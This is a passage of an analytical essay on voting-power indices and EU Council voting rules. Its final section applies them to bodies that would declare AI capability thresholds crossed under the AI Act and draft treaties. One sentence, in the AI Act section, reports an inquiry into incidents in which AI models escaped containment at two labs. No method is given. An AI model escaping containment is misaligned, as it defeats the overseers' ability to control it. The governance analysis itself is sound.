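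The 90 per cent figure should be treated with caution. Widgrén (2006), in *Budget Allocation in an Expanding EU*, explains that he and Kauppi tried all 32,768 ways of dividing the 15 members into two groups with different probabilities of voting yes. France and Germany were in the same group in 95 of the 100 best-fitting divisions, compared with about half of all divisions. This is consistent with what is known about Franco-German cooperation, but a search through so many divisions will also find some that fit the data by accident.

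Widgrén also reports a simpler test, with the equation

budget share = α + β × Shapley–Shubik index

If voting power alone determined the budget, α would be 0 and β would be 1. With 46 observations, each averaging a country's share over a period of stable membership, the estimates were −0.010 and 1.119, neither significantly different from the predicted value. When Widgrén added an allowance for France and Germany, β was 1.003. The fit is close even though the formula includes nothing about farms or incomes. But the equation can't separate the effect of votes from the effect of size, because large states have more farmers as well as more votes and would probably receive more money even if votes did not matter.

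The 2004 enlargement was a harder test, because ten mostly small and poor countries gained votes at once. Widgrén used their voting power to predict that they would receive about a quarter of the budget and that enlargement would cost the older members €20.1 billion a year, net of the new members' contributions. The actual net cost in 2005 was €4.0 billion. The model also wrongly predicted that Spain would pay in more than it received and that Sweden would receive more than it paid.

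Widgrén replied that the model describes the long run and that payments to the new members were rising. The older members had also settled the spending plan for 2000 to 2006 before the newcomers could vote, and had capped any country's receipts at 4 per cent of its national income. These are good explanations of the error, but the early spending deal supports the critics, because the governments that set the terms first could limit what the others' votes would later be worth. An index calculated from the new voting rule does not include that advantage.

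Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz (2015), in *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, extended the data to 2012 and used statistical methods better suited to shares. They also tried another measure of power, the nucleolus, which divides a prize to minimize the greatest complaint of any coalition. In the three-member body where A needs either B or C, and B and C can pass nothing without A, the nucleolus gives A the whole prize because B and C underbid each other, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives A two thirds.

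The table shows how much a state's budget share rises, in percentage points, when its share of power or of EU farm production is one point higher:

| Method and measure of power | One more point of power | One more point of farm production |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, Shapley–Shubik index | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Improved method, Shapley–Shubik index | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Improved method, nucleolus | 0.16 | 0.24 |

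Power still matters in every row, but much less when it is measured by the nucleolus. Zaporozhets and colleagues conclude that Kauppi and Widgrén had exaggerated the role of power, and that solidarity with poorer and more agricultural countries also matters. They found that power indices explained the budget better than raw voting weights did, which is modest evidence that calculating an index adds something to counting votes.

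The data are less helpful for choosing between indices. With enlargement taken into account, the Shapley–Shubik index explained 88 per cent of the variation in budget shares and the nucleolus 87 per cent, although the two can differ greatly. After the 1973 enlargement, the nucleolus gave each of the four largest states a quarter of the power and the other five none, yet every member received some money. The Banzhaf index fitted about as well overall, but many of the other variables in the equation had no significant effect when it was used.

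### Why money and regulation give different answers

In Felsenthal and Machover's terms, budget decisions are about prize power and regulation is about influence, so a measure that works for one may not work for the other. But the indices perform similarly on the budget, which gives little support to the two authors' claim that prizes and influence require different formulas.

There is also a simpler reason to expect the indices to match budget decisions better than regulatory ones. Each government wants more money for its own country, so none is isolated by its opinions or favoured by being near the centre. This is close to what an a priori index assumes. In a dispute over regulation, some governments are much closer to the likely compromise than others, and these differences can matter more than differences in votes. The budget studies therefore test the indices where the main objection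 to them is weakest.

Widgrén argues that voting power affects the result even when governments agree without voting, because they bargain "in the shadow of a vote". The Council makes budget decisions every year, and a state that does badly on one item may do better on another. Averages over many budgets may reveal a small but regular advantage that does not appear in a set of 66 unrelated proposals.

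Luck is a further difficulty. Schneider and colleagues think it very unlikely that a government would stay lucky over many decisions. This is true if its position changes from one issue to the next, but a government with stable views near the centre could be lucky for decades. Garrett and Tsebelis believed the Benelux countries were in this position, though they would have attributed the countries' success to power rather than luck.

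A 2012 dispute over banking supervision shows that a government's distance from the outcome can be a misleading measure of its success. Germany and four other states wanted the European Central Bank to supervise only the largest banks, a position coded as 0. Seventeen states wanted it to supervise every eurozone bank directly, coded as 100. Greece, at 70, wanted the system to cover all banks, with the central bank directly supervising only about 130 of the largest. The final agreement followed the Greek position. On this measure Greece, in the middle of a debt crisis, was the most successful government and Germany the least. But Greece had probably chosen the obvious compromise. Germany had mainly wanted to protect its smaller banks, and national authorities kept day-to-day supervision of those, so a different scale could have made Germany look much more successful.

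### What evidence could count against an index?

Felsenthal and Machover reply to all these studies that a priori power is not a forecast. Nurmi (2011), in *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices*, agrees that an index which treats all coalitions as equally likely will describe a body badly if many coalitions can hardly ever form there.

But the defenders also call a priori power the best available estimate of a member's long-term average power, which evidence can test. Evidence would count against that claim if a simpler estimate, such as equal power for every member or power in proportion to population, regularly did better across many issues and several institutions. The findings of Pajala and Widgrén and of Zaporozhets and colleagues mildly support the defenders, while Bailer's do not. The defenders also need to specify how long the long run is, because no evidence could show that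 Widgrén's budget model is wrong if every failed forecast can be explained by saying that too little time has passed.

Felsenthal and Machover's prediction that the Treaty of Nice would bring the enlarged Council close to paralysis could more easily be proved wrong. König and Junge report that the adoption rate was still above 90 per cent after enlargement, which counts against the prediction. This evidence is not conclusive, because a Commission that expects trouble may propose fewer or weaker laws. A defender of the prediction could still check whether the Commission's proposals became fewer or less ambitious.

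Changes in the voting rule are the best tests, because they alter the index while much else stays the same. When the Lisbon rule took effect in November 2014, Germany's a priori power rose sharply. Germany less often voted against laws or abstained in 2014–2019 than in 2009–2014, as expected if its influence had grown. But the new coalition that took office in Berlin in 2013 could also explain the change, and Germany remained one of the most frequent dissenters.

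If repeated changes of this kind had no effect on laws or budgets, the index would still describe the voting rule correctly, but a designer would have much less reason to equalise the members' Banzhaf measures. The present evidence does not show that such changes have no effect. It suggests that votes matter more for budgets than for regulation, and that in regulation they often matter less than a government's position.

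Britain's departure in 2020 changed the power of all the remaining members and removed one of the Council's most frequent dissenters, so a government may have gained votes relative to the others while losing an ally. Separating these effects requires information about each government's positions before and after 2020. Arregui and Perarnaud (2022), in *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union*, updated the project's data for such comparisons between governments. The latest version, *DEU IV*, covers 113 disputed points from 2019 to 2024 but concentrates on Parliament, recording the positions of Parliament's party groups, the Commission and the Council. *Interview based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU* identifies four other large collections of interviews and a newer data set based on debates in the Council, which may help show what governments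 wanted when they did not vote against a law.

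## What power indices did in EU treaty negotiations

If power indices mislead designers, there should be a treaty voting rule that turned out badly because governments trusted an index. Governments disagreed over the Council's voting rule in 1994, at Nice in 2000, over the draft Constitution in 2003 and 2004, and again in 2007. Scholars published index calculations on all four disputes.

### The blocking minority of 1994

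In early 1994 the Council had 12 members with 76 votes between them, and 23 votes could block a proposal. Four more countries, including Norway, hoped to join, which would bring the total to 90 votes and, under the plan, raise the blocking minority to 27. John Major, the British prime minister, threatened to veto the change and then backed down, and several of his own MPs called for his resignation. Under the old threshold, two large states could block a proposal with the help of any third member except Luxembourg, whereas under the new one they would need seven votes from other members. Major's consolation was the Ioannina decision, which according to Widgrén allowed a minority of 23 votes to delay a proposal by three months.

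Johnston (1995), in *The Conflict over Qualified Majority Voting in the European Union Council*, applied two power indices to the quarrel. He found that the four largest states, including Britain, would have more power with a blocking minority of 27 than with 23. If so, Major had risked his job for a threshold that gave Britain less power. Garrett, McLean and Machover (1995) criticised this analysis in the same journal, in *Power, Power Indices and Blocking Power*. A year later, Garrett and Machover took opposite sides in the controversy. In his reply, *Can Power Be Reduced to a Quantitative Index* (1995), Johnston revealed that Iain McLean had refereed the original article and had not wanted his technical objections to hold up publication.

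Johnston had also found that, apart from Luxembourg, countries with more votes had less power. This cannot be right because, as Morriss (1996) pointed out in *Qualified Majority Voting and Power Indices*, a member with more votes than another may have the same power but never less. Madeleine Hosli's Banzhaf indices for the planned Council of 16, which Garrett and his co-authors cited, rise with each increase in votes, from 0.024 for Luxembourg to 0.108 for the largest states.

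The comparison between 23 and 27 is more interesting. The table gives Britain's position in the planned Council of 16 if every vote is a fair coin toss:

| | Blocking minority of 23 | Blocking minority of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Passage probability | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| Britain's Banzhaf measure | 0.060 | 0.107 |
| Share of successful votes that needed Britain's consent | 82% | 73% |
| Share of failed votes that Britain could have rescued | 3.1% | 5.8% |

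Johnston was right that Britain would have more voting power overall with 27. But Major wanted to stop unwelcome laws, and 23 was better for that. Garrett, McLean and Machover noted that some British interests wanted to keep European social rules out of Britain, while others wanted the Council to break up monopolies in other countries. They blamed the "perversity of power indices" for the difficulty of advising either group. Coleman's two measures, in the last two rows, remove much of that difficulty. By these measures, the first group should prefer 23 and the second 27.

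Johnston's article appeared too late to influence the decision. It would have misled a minister who relied on it to defend a right to block, because it addressed a different question.

### Nice and the clause for Germany

In December 2000 the 15 governments met at Nice to prepare for 12 new members. The four largest states kept equal votes, now 29 each out of 345. To pass, a proposal needed enough votes and the support of a majority of the states. If any government asked for a check, the states in favour also had to represent at least 62 per cent of the EU's population.

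Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting*, attribute the population condition to a diplomatic problem. According to press reports, Germany wanted more power because reunification had made it much larger than France, but the French delegation did not want to give up equal votes. The population condition seemed to satisfy both. In a Council of 15, it would have changed the result in 15 of the 32,768 voting patterns and given Germany slightly more power than France. In a Council of 27, with the threshold at 258 votes, it changed the result in three of 134 million patterns, which raised Germany's Banzhaf measure by less than one ten-millionth.

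The treaty also contained two different thresholds for the same Council. One declaration required 258 votes, while another set the blocking minority at 91, which implies a threshold of 255. The passage probability was 1.7 per cent with 258 votes and 2.0 per cent with 255, compared with 7.8 per cent in the Council of 15. The 255-vote threshold eventually applied.

Most of this fall comes from enlargement. When members vote by coin toss, the yes votes average half the total, and they vary less around that average when there are more members, because individual votes offset one another. The standard deviation was about 14 per cent of all votes in the Council of 15 and 12 per cent in the Council of 27. The threshold of 71 per cent was therefore one and a half standard deviations above the average in the Council of 15, while the new threshold of 74 per cent was two above it in the Council of 27.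 The governments would have had to lower the threshold to keep the passage probability constant, but they raised it.

Hosli had warned before Nice, in *Power, Connected Coalitions, and Efficiency*, that enlargement would favour the status quo unless the threshold was lowered. Felsenthal and Machover had also recommended, in a report written before the summit, that votes be proportional to the square root of population. With a threshold of 60 per cent, an adapted version of that rule would have given a passage probability of about 20 per cent. The report was available to the delegations but had no effect. After the summit, Felsenthal and Machover warned of "sclerosis" in the Council.

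### A negotiator's objections

Axel Moberg, who had worked on the negotiations for the Swedish foreign ministry, objected to such calculations. Hosli and Machover quote him at length in *The Nice Treaty and Voting Rules in the Council*. He wrote that governments at Nice wanted to be sure that they and like-minded states could block decisions that threatened their national interests, and were not trying to become pivotal. He also saw "hardly any risk of serious deadlock", because officials negotiate over a proposal for months or years until nearly everyone can accept it.

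Hosli and Machover conceded that academics had paid too little attention to blocking. Being outvoted by foreigners embarrasses a minister at home more than failing to persuade them does, so governments value the power to block decisions more than the power to pass them. But they rejected Moberg's measure of blocking power, which divides a state's votes by the number needed to block. Suppose three members have 4, 2 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 5 to pass, so 3 votes can block it. On Moberg's measure, the member with 2 votes has twice the blocking power of the member with 1. But the two have equal power, because each needs the other or the largest member to block a proposal, while the largest member can block alone.

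They argued less convincingly that being pivotal is virtually the same as getting one's way, which is true only if votes are like coin tosses.

Coleman's power to prevent action shows what the governments gained at Nice. Germany's consent was necessary in 73 per cent of successful votes under the 1995 rule and in about 81 per cent under the Nice rule for 27 members, although its Banzhaf measure fell from 0.113 to 0.033. In terms of what Moberg says governments wanted, the German negotiators had increased their country's power, even though the Banzhaf measure alone would suggest that they had given most of it away. Sozański (2014), in *The Conception of Blocking Power as a Key to the Understanding*, argues that blocking explains much about the design of the Council's rules from the beginning to the Lisbon Treaty. He measures blocking power by the number of small blocking coalitions that a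 state can form.

### Did the Council slow down?

Evidence from before the 2004 enlargement was mixed. Hosli and Machover acknowledged that Jonathan Golub's research on how quickly the Council adopted directives partly supported Moberg, but other studies, which included regulations, found growing delays. Hosli and Machover expected the Nice rule to make delays much worse, so that negotiations that had taken months or years would take years or even decades unless governments watered proposals down.

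The Nice rule applied from November 2004 to October 2014. The high adoption rate that König and Junge found after enlargement suggests Moberg was right about deadlock. The adoption rate does not measure how long each law took, so negotiations may still have slowed.

The forecast of paralysis probably failed because it treated votes as independent, whereas governments that often agree can still reach a high threshold. The negotiators at Nice ignored a correct calculation, but doing so did much less harm than the analysts had expected.

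### Where the square root comes from

The square-root rule starts from citizens rather than governments. Lionel Penrose assumed that the citizens of each country vote on every proposal and that their minister follows the majority. He then asked how much power each minister should have if all citizens are to have equal influence.

In a country with K voters who toss fair coins, one voter is decisive if the others are evenly split. For large K, the probability of this is approximately

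√(2 / πK)

The minister is then pivotal in the Council with probability ψ, the country's Banzhaf measure. A citizen's influence on the Council's decision is the product of the two:

√(2 / πK) × ψ

For this to be the same in every country, ψ must be proportional to √K. If everyone votes, a German is decisive within Germany about once in 11,400 votes and a Maltese citizen within Malta about once in 790. Germany therefore needs about 14 times Malta's power in the Council, although it has about 200 times as many people.

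The rule applies to power, and giving countries votes in proportion to √K does not guarantee them power in the same proportion. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, found a threshold at which every country's Banzhaf index is almost identical to its share of the votes. For 25 members, the threshold was 62 per cent of the votes. The proposal became known as the Jagiellonian Compromise, after their university in Kraków.

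Życzkowski and Słomczyński also argue that square-root weights minimize the chance that the Council will overrule a majority of citizens. Their example is a union of two states, with 36 million and 4 million people. If 19 million people in the large state support a law and everyone else opposes it, weights proportional to population let 19 million people defeat 21 million. But square-root weights of 6 and 2 would give the same result, because the large state would still outvote the small one. The advantage appears only on average and in larger unions. It also depends on citizens voting independently, and Gelman and his colleagues found that this assumption does not hold in real elections.

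### Poland and the double majority

In 2003 the Convention on the Future of Europe, which drafted a constitution for the EU, proposed replacing the weighted votes with a double majority. A law would need the support of half the states, representing 60 per cent of the population. The table compares this with the other two rules for a Council of 25, using the figures of Życzkowski and Słomczyński:

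| Rule | Germany's Banzhaf index | Poland's | Malta's | Passage probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 8.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Draft Constitution | 13.4% | 6.7% | 1.6% | 22.5% |
| Square root, 62 per cent | 10.4% | 7.1% | 0.7% | 16.6% |

Spain and Poland stood to lose the most from the Convention's proposal, and the December 2003 summit failed mainly because of disagreement over the voting rules. In June 2004 governments agreed on a stricter double majority of 55 per cent of the states and 65 per cent of the population.

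Sweden had proposed square-root votes before Nice, but its delegation insisted that the formula was merely convenient arithmetic. The later campaign for the Jagiellonian Compromise was openly scientific. According to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008), about 50 scientists supported the compromise in an open letter to the governments in 2004. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (Kurth, 2007) describes how the Polish government put the proposal forward in negotiations on a new treaty after French and Dutch voters had rejected the Constitution.

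The table suggests why Poland wanted the square root rule. The Nice rule gave Poland almost as much power as Germany, but the other governments would not keep it. The square root rule would have given Poland about two thirds of Germany's power, while the double majority would have given it half. The argument from equal citizenship applied equally to every country, but only Poland pressed for the square root rule in 2007, and it clearly stood to gain.

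The June 2007 summit confirmed the double majority agreed in 2004 instead of adopting the square root rule Poland wanted. The double majority became part of the Lisbon Treaty, but the summit delayed it until November 2014, with a transition period until March 2017. Analysts had meanwhile tried to reach officials. In *Analysis of QM Rule adopted by the Council of the European Union*, Felsenthal and Machover (2007) compared the new rule with the Nice rule and the Jagiellonian Compromise. They circulated the paper to EU practitioners, and the Czech government's website carried Machover's slides on the same comparison.

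Felsenthal and Machover (2007), in *The QM Rule in the Nice and EU Reform Treaties*, put the probability of a proposal passing under the Lisbon rule at 13 per cent. They welcomed the increase over Nice, as did Lane and Maeland (2008) in *The EU's Decisiveness according to Lisbon*. However, Felsenthal and Machover found the new rule less fair than Nice by Penrose's standard. Their projection for 2015 gave Malta 140 per cent more relative power than it should have and Greece 17 per cent less. The double majority favours the largest states because it counts population and the smallest because it counts states, at the expense of those in between.

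Felsenthal and Machover also considered the condition that a blocking minority must include at least four states. They called its effect on voting power negligible, because in 2015 it would affect only ten coalitions of three large states, such as Germany, France and Italy. Garrett and Tsebelis's objection is strongest here, because the calculation gives those ten coalitions the same weight as any other ten of the 134 million possible voting patterns. Three large neighbours with similar economies are much more likely to vote together than the members of most other coalitions, so the condition could matter far more in practice than it does in the index.

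### What governments sought

In *Veto Power*, Slapin (2011) used governments' positions on many issues in the negotiations for the 1997 Amsterdam Treaty to compare two explanations of who wins in treaty bargaining. The first is that large states prevail because of their size and resources. The second is that the states closest to the status quo prevail, because every government must agree to a new treaty and these states lose least if there is none. The second explanation fitted the outcomes better, and small states sceptical of integration, especially the Nordic ones, got their way most often.

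Slapin then followed the disputes over Council votes and the number of commissioners from before the 1995 enlargement to Lisbon. In his account, large states had to give way at both Amsterdam and Nice to small states that preferred the existing rules, and reform became possible only when the Convention, which worked under different rules, prepared the text. This account fits Amsterdam better than Nice, where the large states did gain some weight, with Germany's votes rising from five times Luxembourg's to more than seven times. It fits 2003 and 2004 well, because governments had to make the Convention's double majority stricter before all of them would accept it.

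Slapin adds that a veto has force only if the state using it cannot easily leave and the others cannot credibly threaten to expel that state. In the 1970s Britain could still threaten to leave the Community. As its economy became more dependent on Europe, that threat lost credibility, but Britain's threats to block progress became more effective.

These findings explain the choice of a voting rule by preferences, the status quo and the need for unanimity, which supports Garrett and Tsebelis's method. They do not show that a power index is a poor guide to which rule to choose. A government can use an index to work out which rule it prefers, and a spatial model to judge which rule the others would accept.

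### Did an index make any choice worse?

None of these disputes shows a government adopting a worse rule because it trusted an index. This is only weak evidence in favour of the indices, because most negotiators ignored them. Johnston came closest to a harmful use by confusing overall power with the power to block, but that analysis came after the event. Poland openly relied on Penrose's theory but failed to change the rule.

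Ignoring the indices did lead to mistakes. At Nice, the governments tried to give Germany more power than France in the enlarged Council, but the condition they adopted had practically no effect. The extra vote for Denmark and Ireland in 1981 was similarly useless. Anyone could have found both mistakes by listing the winning coalitions, without assuming how likely each one was. The warning of paralysis, which proved wrong, did depend on such an assumption.

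### Brexit and the present proposals

When Britain left in 2020, the Lisbon rule adjusted automatically. Based on 2019 populations, Germany's share of the EU's people rose from 16 to 19 per cent and Poland's from 7.4 to 8.5 per cent. But Poland lost an ally on some subjects. The nine members outside the euro, including Britain, had 33.4 per cent of the EU's population and could have blocked a law with the support of one more state the size of Portugal. The remaining eight had 23.5 per cent and would have needed support from states with a combined population larger than Spain's. An a priori index reflects Poland's gain in weight but not the loss of its ally.

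The Lisbon rule is also less affected by enlargement than the old weighted votes were, because its thresholds are closer to half. If each state votes by coin toss, the chance that at least 55 per cent support a proposal is 35 per cent with 27 members and would be 31 per cent with 36. The effect on the population condition depends on which countries join.

Proposals for reform have focused on extending qualified majority voting to subjects that still require unanimity, such as foreign policy and taxation. In 2023 a group of experts appointed by the French and German governments suggested combining this with a double majority of 60 per cent of the states and 60 per cent of the population. In a Council of 27, 11 states of any size could then block a law, instead of 13, while a minority of large states would need more than 40 per cent of the population to do so, instead of 35. This would strengthen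 small states, which have the most to fear from losing their vetoes.

Analysts still use indices for such questions, as in the 2026 study of reforms to the present rule. Its count of winning coalitions can show how a new threshold would redistribute voting power. But every government, including those that value their veto most, must consent to any extension of majority voting.

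## What the dispute implies for a body that declares AI capability thresholds crossed

No international body yet has the authority to declare that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has crossed a capability threshold and so trigger agreed restrictions. Such a trigger body exists only in draft treaties, though the EU has a working procedure that resembles one. The designers of a trigger body would be in much the same position as the negotiators of the Council's voting rules, because they would have to write the rules before knowing which countries, companies or AI models the decisions would affect.

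### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are classified as posing systemic risk. These companies must, for example, evaluate the models and reduce the risks, but the classification does not by itself stop anyone from training or selling a model.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model receives this classification if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

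The Commission decides in both routes, but the default depends on how much computation the provider used. The provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it is an exception, but under *Article 52* the model stays classified if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. A model below that level is not classified unless its capabilities qualify it or the Commission acts.

A scientific panel of independent experts can warn the European Commission about an AI model. The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026 and gives its size as 60 members in *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a formal warning, called a qualified alert, needs the votes of a simple majority of the members, which is 31 of 60. If a third of the members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but the AI Office, the Commission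 department that enforces the law, can refuse the request.

An alert does not bind anyone. Under Article 90 the Commission "may" respond by using its investigative powers, and it can classify a model without waiting for an alert. If we treat the Commission and the 60 experts as voters on classification, a coalition wins if and only if it includes the Commission. Each expert's formal power, by the Banzhaf measure, is therefore zero, as Luxembourg's was in 1958. Within the panel, though, an expert would be pivotal in about one vote in ten if every expert voted by tossing a coin.

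The zero correctly describes the legal rule but probably understates the panel's influence. Under *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, alerts should trigger follow-ups such as investigations. The panel has also contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiry into incidents in which models escaped containment at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). By contributing questions, the panel can affect what the Commission learns and therefore what it decides.

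### Changing the EU's compute threshold

Only the Commission can propose a new compute threshold under the EU's AI Act, and it does so through a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without new legislation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, sets out the current procedure. Parliament and the Council cannot amend the text of a delegated act, but either can stop it from taking effect by objecting within three months, and either can extend this period by another three.

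Under the EU treaties, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, so absent members in effect support the Commission. In the Council, an objection needs 20 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the population. Any eight governments can therefore block a Council objection to a new threshold, whereas the Commission needs the support of at least 15 governments to pass an ordinary law. If each government decided its vote by coin toss, the Council would object less than 1 per cent of the time.

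Parliament and the Council can each revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. But revocation would not undo a change already in force, and it would stop the Commission from making later changes that the objectors might want.

The procedure also protects the Commission when it does nothing. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Luca Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold dated from 2023, and tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Under the law, the Commission must change the threshold "when necessary", which leaves it considerable discretion over when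 to act.

Garrett and Tsebelis's criticism of power indices applies here. A power index for the Council's objection rule measures how easily governments can stop a change, but it doesn't account for their having to wait for the Commission to propose one.

### Two draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until they can make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

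Scher and his co-authors' draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. They limit computation instead because it is easier to measure.

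The draft creates a technical body with two emergency powers. It can pause a training run or a class of runs if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Its director-general can also change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council initially has two members, the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

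A new threshold lasts beyond 30 days only if both member governments approve it, and a pause lasts only if neither vetoes it. Each government has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 in either case, and if both decided by tossing a coin, the threshold or pause would survive a quarter of the time. But if the governments do nothing, a new threshold lapses and a pause continues. A government can therefore block a threshold by waiting, but to end a pause it has to cast a veto and take responsibility for it. The index does not show this difference because it assumes that everyone votes.

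*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a much larger council of 15 members. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to countries elected with regard to geographical balance. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. Here too, the director-general can change thresholds for 30 days. To keep a change in force, the council seeks consensus for 24 hours, after which a majority of the members present and voting is enough.

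If all 15 members attend and vote by coin toss, the council approves a change half the time, and each member has a Banzhaf measure of 0.21. But the draft also requires two thirds of the council to be present. Suppose nine members support a change and six oppose it. The opponents lose if they attend, but if they stay away, only nine members are present, one short of the ten needed, and the change lapses. If opponents always did this, a change would need ten supporters, and its chance of surviving would fall from 50 to 15 per cent.

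The quorum presumably exists to ensure broad participation, but if a change lapses by default, it also lets any six members block the change by staying away. If the change instead stood until a majority rejected it, six supporters could keep it in force the same way against nine opponents. An ordinary power index would miss both possibilities, although an analyst could include absence as a third choice.

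The table sets out these procedures side by side.

| Decision | Who starts it | Who can decide or object | If nobody else acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: classify a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | the law presumes it | Commission, after hearing the provider | the classification stands |
| AI Act: classify a model by decision | Commission, with or without an alert | Commission | no classification by this route |
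| AI Act: change the compute threshold | Commission | Parliament or Council can object | the change takes effect |
| US–China draft: pause a training run | technical body | either government can veto | the pause continues |
| US–China draft: emergency change of threshold | director-general | both governments must approve | the change lapses after 30 days |
| 15-member draft: emergency change of threshold | director-general | majority of members voting | the change lapses after 30 days |

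Neither draft is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A more recent version in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still lets the members of an Executive Council modify the agreement, and it starts with the United States and China.

### Reversing the default

A hypothetical trigger body of seven members, each with one vote, illustrates the effect of the choice of default. A technical panel reports that an AI model has crossed a threshold, and the treaty requires a halt of fixed length if the finding takes effect. One version of the treaty requires five members to vote to adopt the finding, while the other lets it take effect unless five members vote to overturn it.

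| If every vote is a fair coin toss | Five votes to adopt | Five votes to overturn |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's Banzhaf measure | 15/64 = 0.23 | 15/64 = 0.23 |
| Each member's share of power | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Probability that the finding takes effect | 29/128 = 0.23 | 99/128 = 0.77 |
| Share of successful findings that a given member could have stopped | 15/29 = 52% | 15/99 = 15% |
| Share of failed findings that a given member could have saved | 15/99 = 15% | 15/29 = 52% |

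A member is pivotal under the adoption rule if exactly four of the other six vote for the finding, and under the overturning rule if exactly four of them vote against it. Each happens in 15 of the 64 ways the other six can vote, so a member's Banzhaf measure is the same under both rules, as is its share of power. But the finding is more than three times as likely to take effect under the overturning rule as under the adoption rule.

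Passage probability shows this difference, and Coleman's two measures, in the last two rows, show how it affects a member. When the default changes, a government that fears an unjustified halt loses much of its power to prevent one, while a government that fears missing a real danger gains the same amount of power to keep a finding in place. The Banzhaf measure does not show this difference, just as it did not in John Major's 1994 quarrel over the blocking minority.

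The calculation also changes if it includes the technical panel. No halt can begin without a finding, so the panel is an eighth voter whose agreement is always necessary. Its Banzhaf measure is 29/128 under the adoption rule and 99/128 under the overturning rule, while each member's is 15/128 under both. The panel's share of total power rises from 22 to 49 per cent. An analyst can therefore detect the reversal with a power index, but only by counting the panel as well as the seven governments. This is a good reason to follow Felsenthal and Machover's advice to model the institutions together.

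Treating each vote as a coin toss is a poor way to forecast decisions here, as it was for the Council. If every number of votes for the finding, from zero to seven, is equally likely, the finding takes effect with probability 3/8 under the adoption rule and 5/8 under the overturning rule. The default still changes the probability, but by less than half as much as it does when votes are coin tosses.

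Fixed opposition has a larger effect. Suppose three members are home to the leading AI companies and always oppose a halt, while the other four toss coins:

| Members' attitudes | Five votes to adopt | Five votes to overturn |
|---|---|---|
| All seven toss coins | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| One always opposes a halt | 7/64 = 0.11 | 42/64 = 0.66 |
| Three always oppose a halt | 0 | 5/16 = 0.31 |
| Three always favour a halt | 11/16 = 0.69 | 1 |

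Three permanent opponents leave only four possible votes in favour, so the adoption rule can never produce a halt. Under the overturning rule, the finding takes effect unless at least two of the other four members join the opponents. Each member's Banzhaf measure, computed from the rule, is still 15/64 in both cases. A designer who looked only at that measure would believe that every member had a fair chance of affecting the result, even though the four undecided members would have no influence under the adoption rule.

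This example strongly supports Garrett and Tsebelis, since a little information about preferences shows that the body cannot do its job. Defenders of the indices could fairly reply that the information might be wrong, and that an overturning rule designed for members sceptical of a halt could be dangerous if most of them favoured one. If three members always favoured a halt, for example, nobody could ever overturn a finding, even a mistaken one.

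### False alarms and missed dangers

Power may not be the designer's main concern, since the members of a trigger body are partly answering the factual question of whether a model has the specified capability. A wrong answer in either direction can do harm, so it makes sense to ask how often each voting rule reaches the correct one.

Suppose each of the seven members judges the panel's finding correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Under the adoption rule, the body fails to act on a correct finding 14.8 per cent of the time and imposes a halt because of a mistaken one 0.5 per cent of the time. Under the overturning rule, which reverses the default, these two rates are swapped.

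The designer must then decide which error is worse, because the power indices alone cannot settle which rule the treaty should use. Someone who expects a missed danger to be catastrophic and irreversible, as MIRI does, should prefer the overturning rule. Someone who thinks most alarms will be false, or that halts will do serious economic harm, has reason to prefer the adoption rule.

The 0.5 per cent figure is probably too low. All seven members would read the same report and might rely on the same tests, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Giving each member independent evidence could reduce errors more than slightly changing the number of votes needed. The US–China draft does something similar, since the two governments run their own verification efforts and receive all the technical body's information.

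### When the body also chooses the terms

So far the members have only been able to accept or reject a finding. Now suppose the panel also proposes how long the halt should last, and the members cannot amend the proposal. The members' ideal lengths are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 months, and the status quo is no halt.

The pivotal member under the adoption rule wants a 3-month halt. A panel that wants a long halt can therefore get almost 6 months by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, even though four of the seven members want 4 months or less.

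The overturning rule gives the panel still more freedom, because only three members need to refuse to overturn its proposal. The hardest of these to win over is the member who wants 5 months, who will accept anything shorter than 10. The panel can therefore impose a halt of almost 10 months, which is longer than any member wants.

| Procedure | Length of halt if the panel wants as much as possible |
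|---|---|
| Five votes to adopt the panel's proposal | almost 6 months |
| Five votes to overturn the panel's proposal | almost 10 months |
| Members can amend the length by simple majority first | 4 months |
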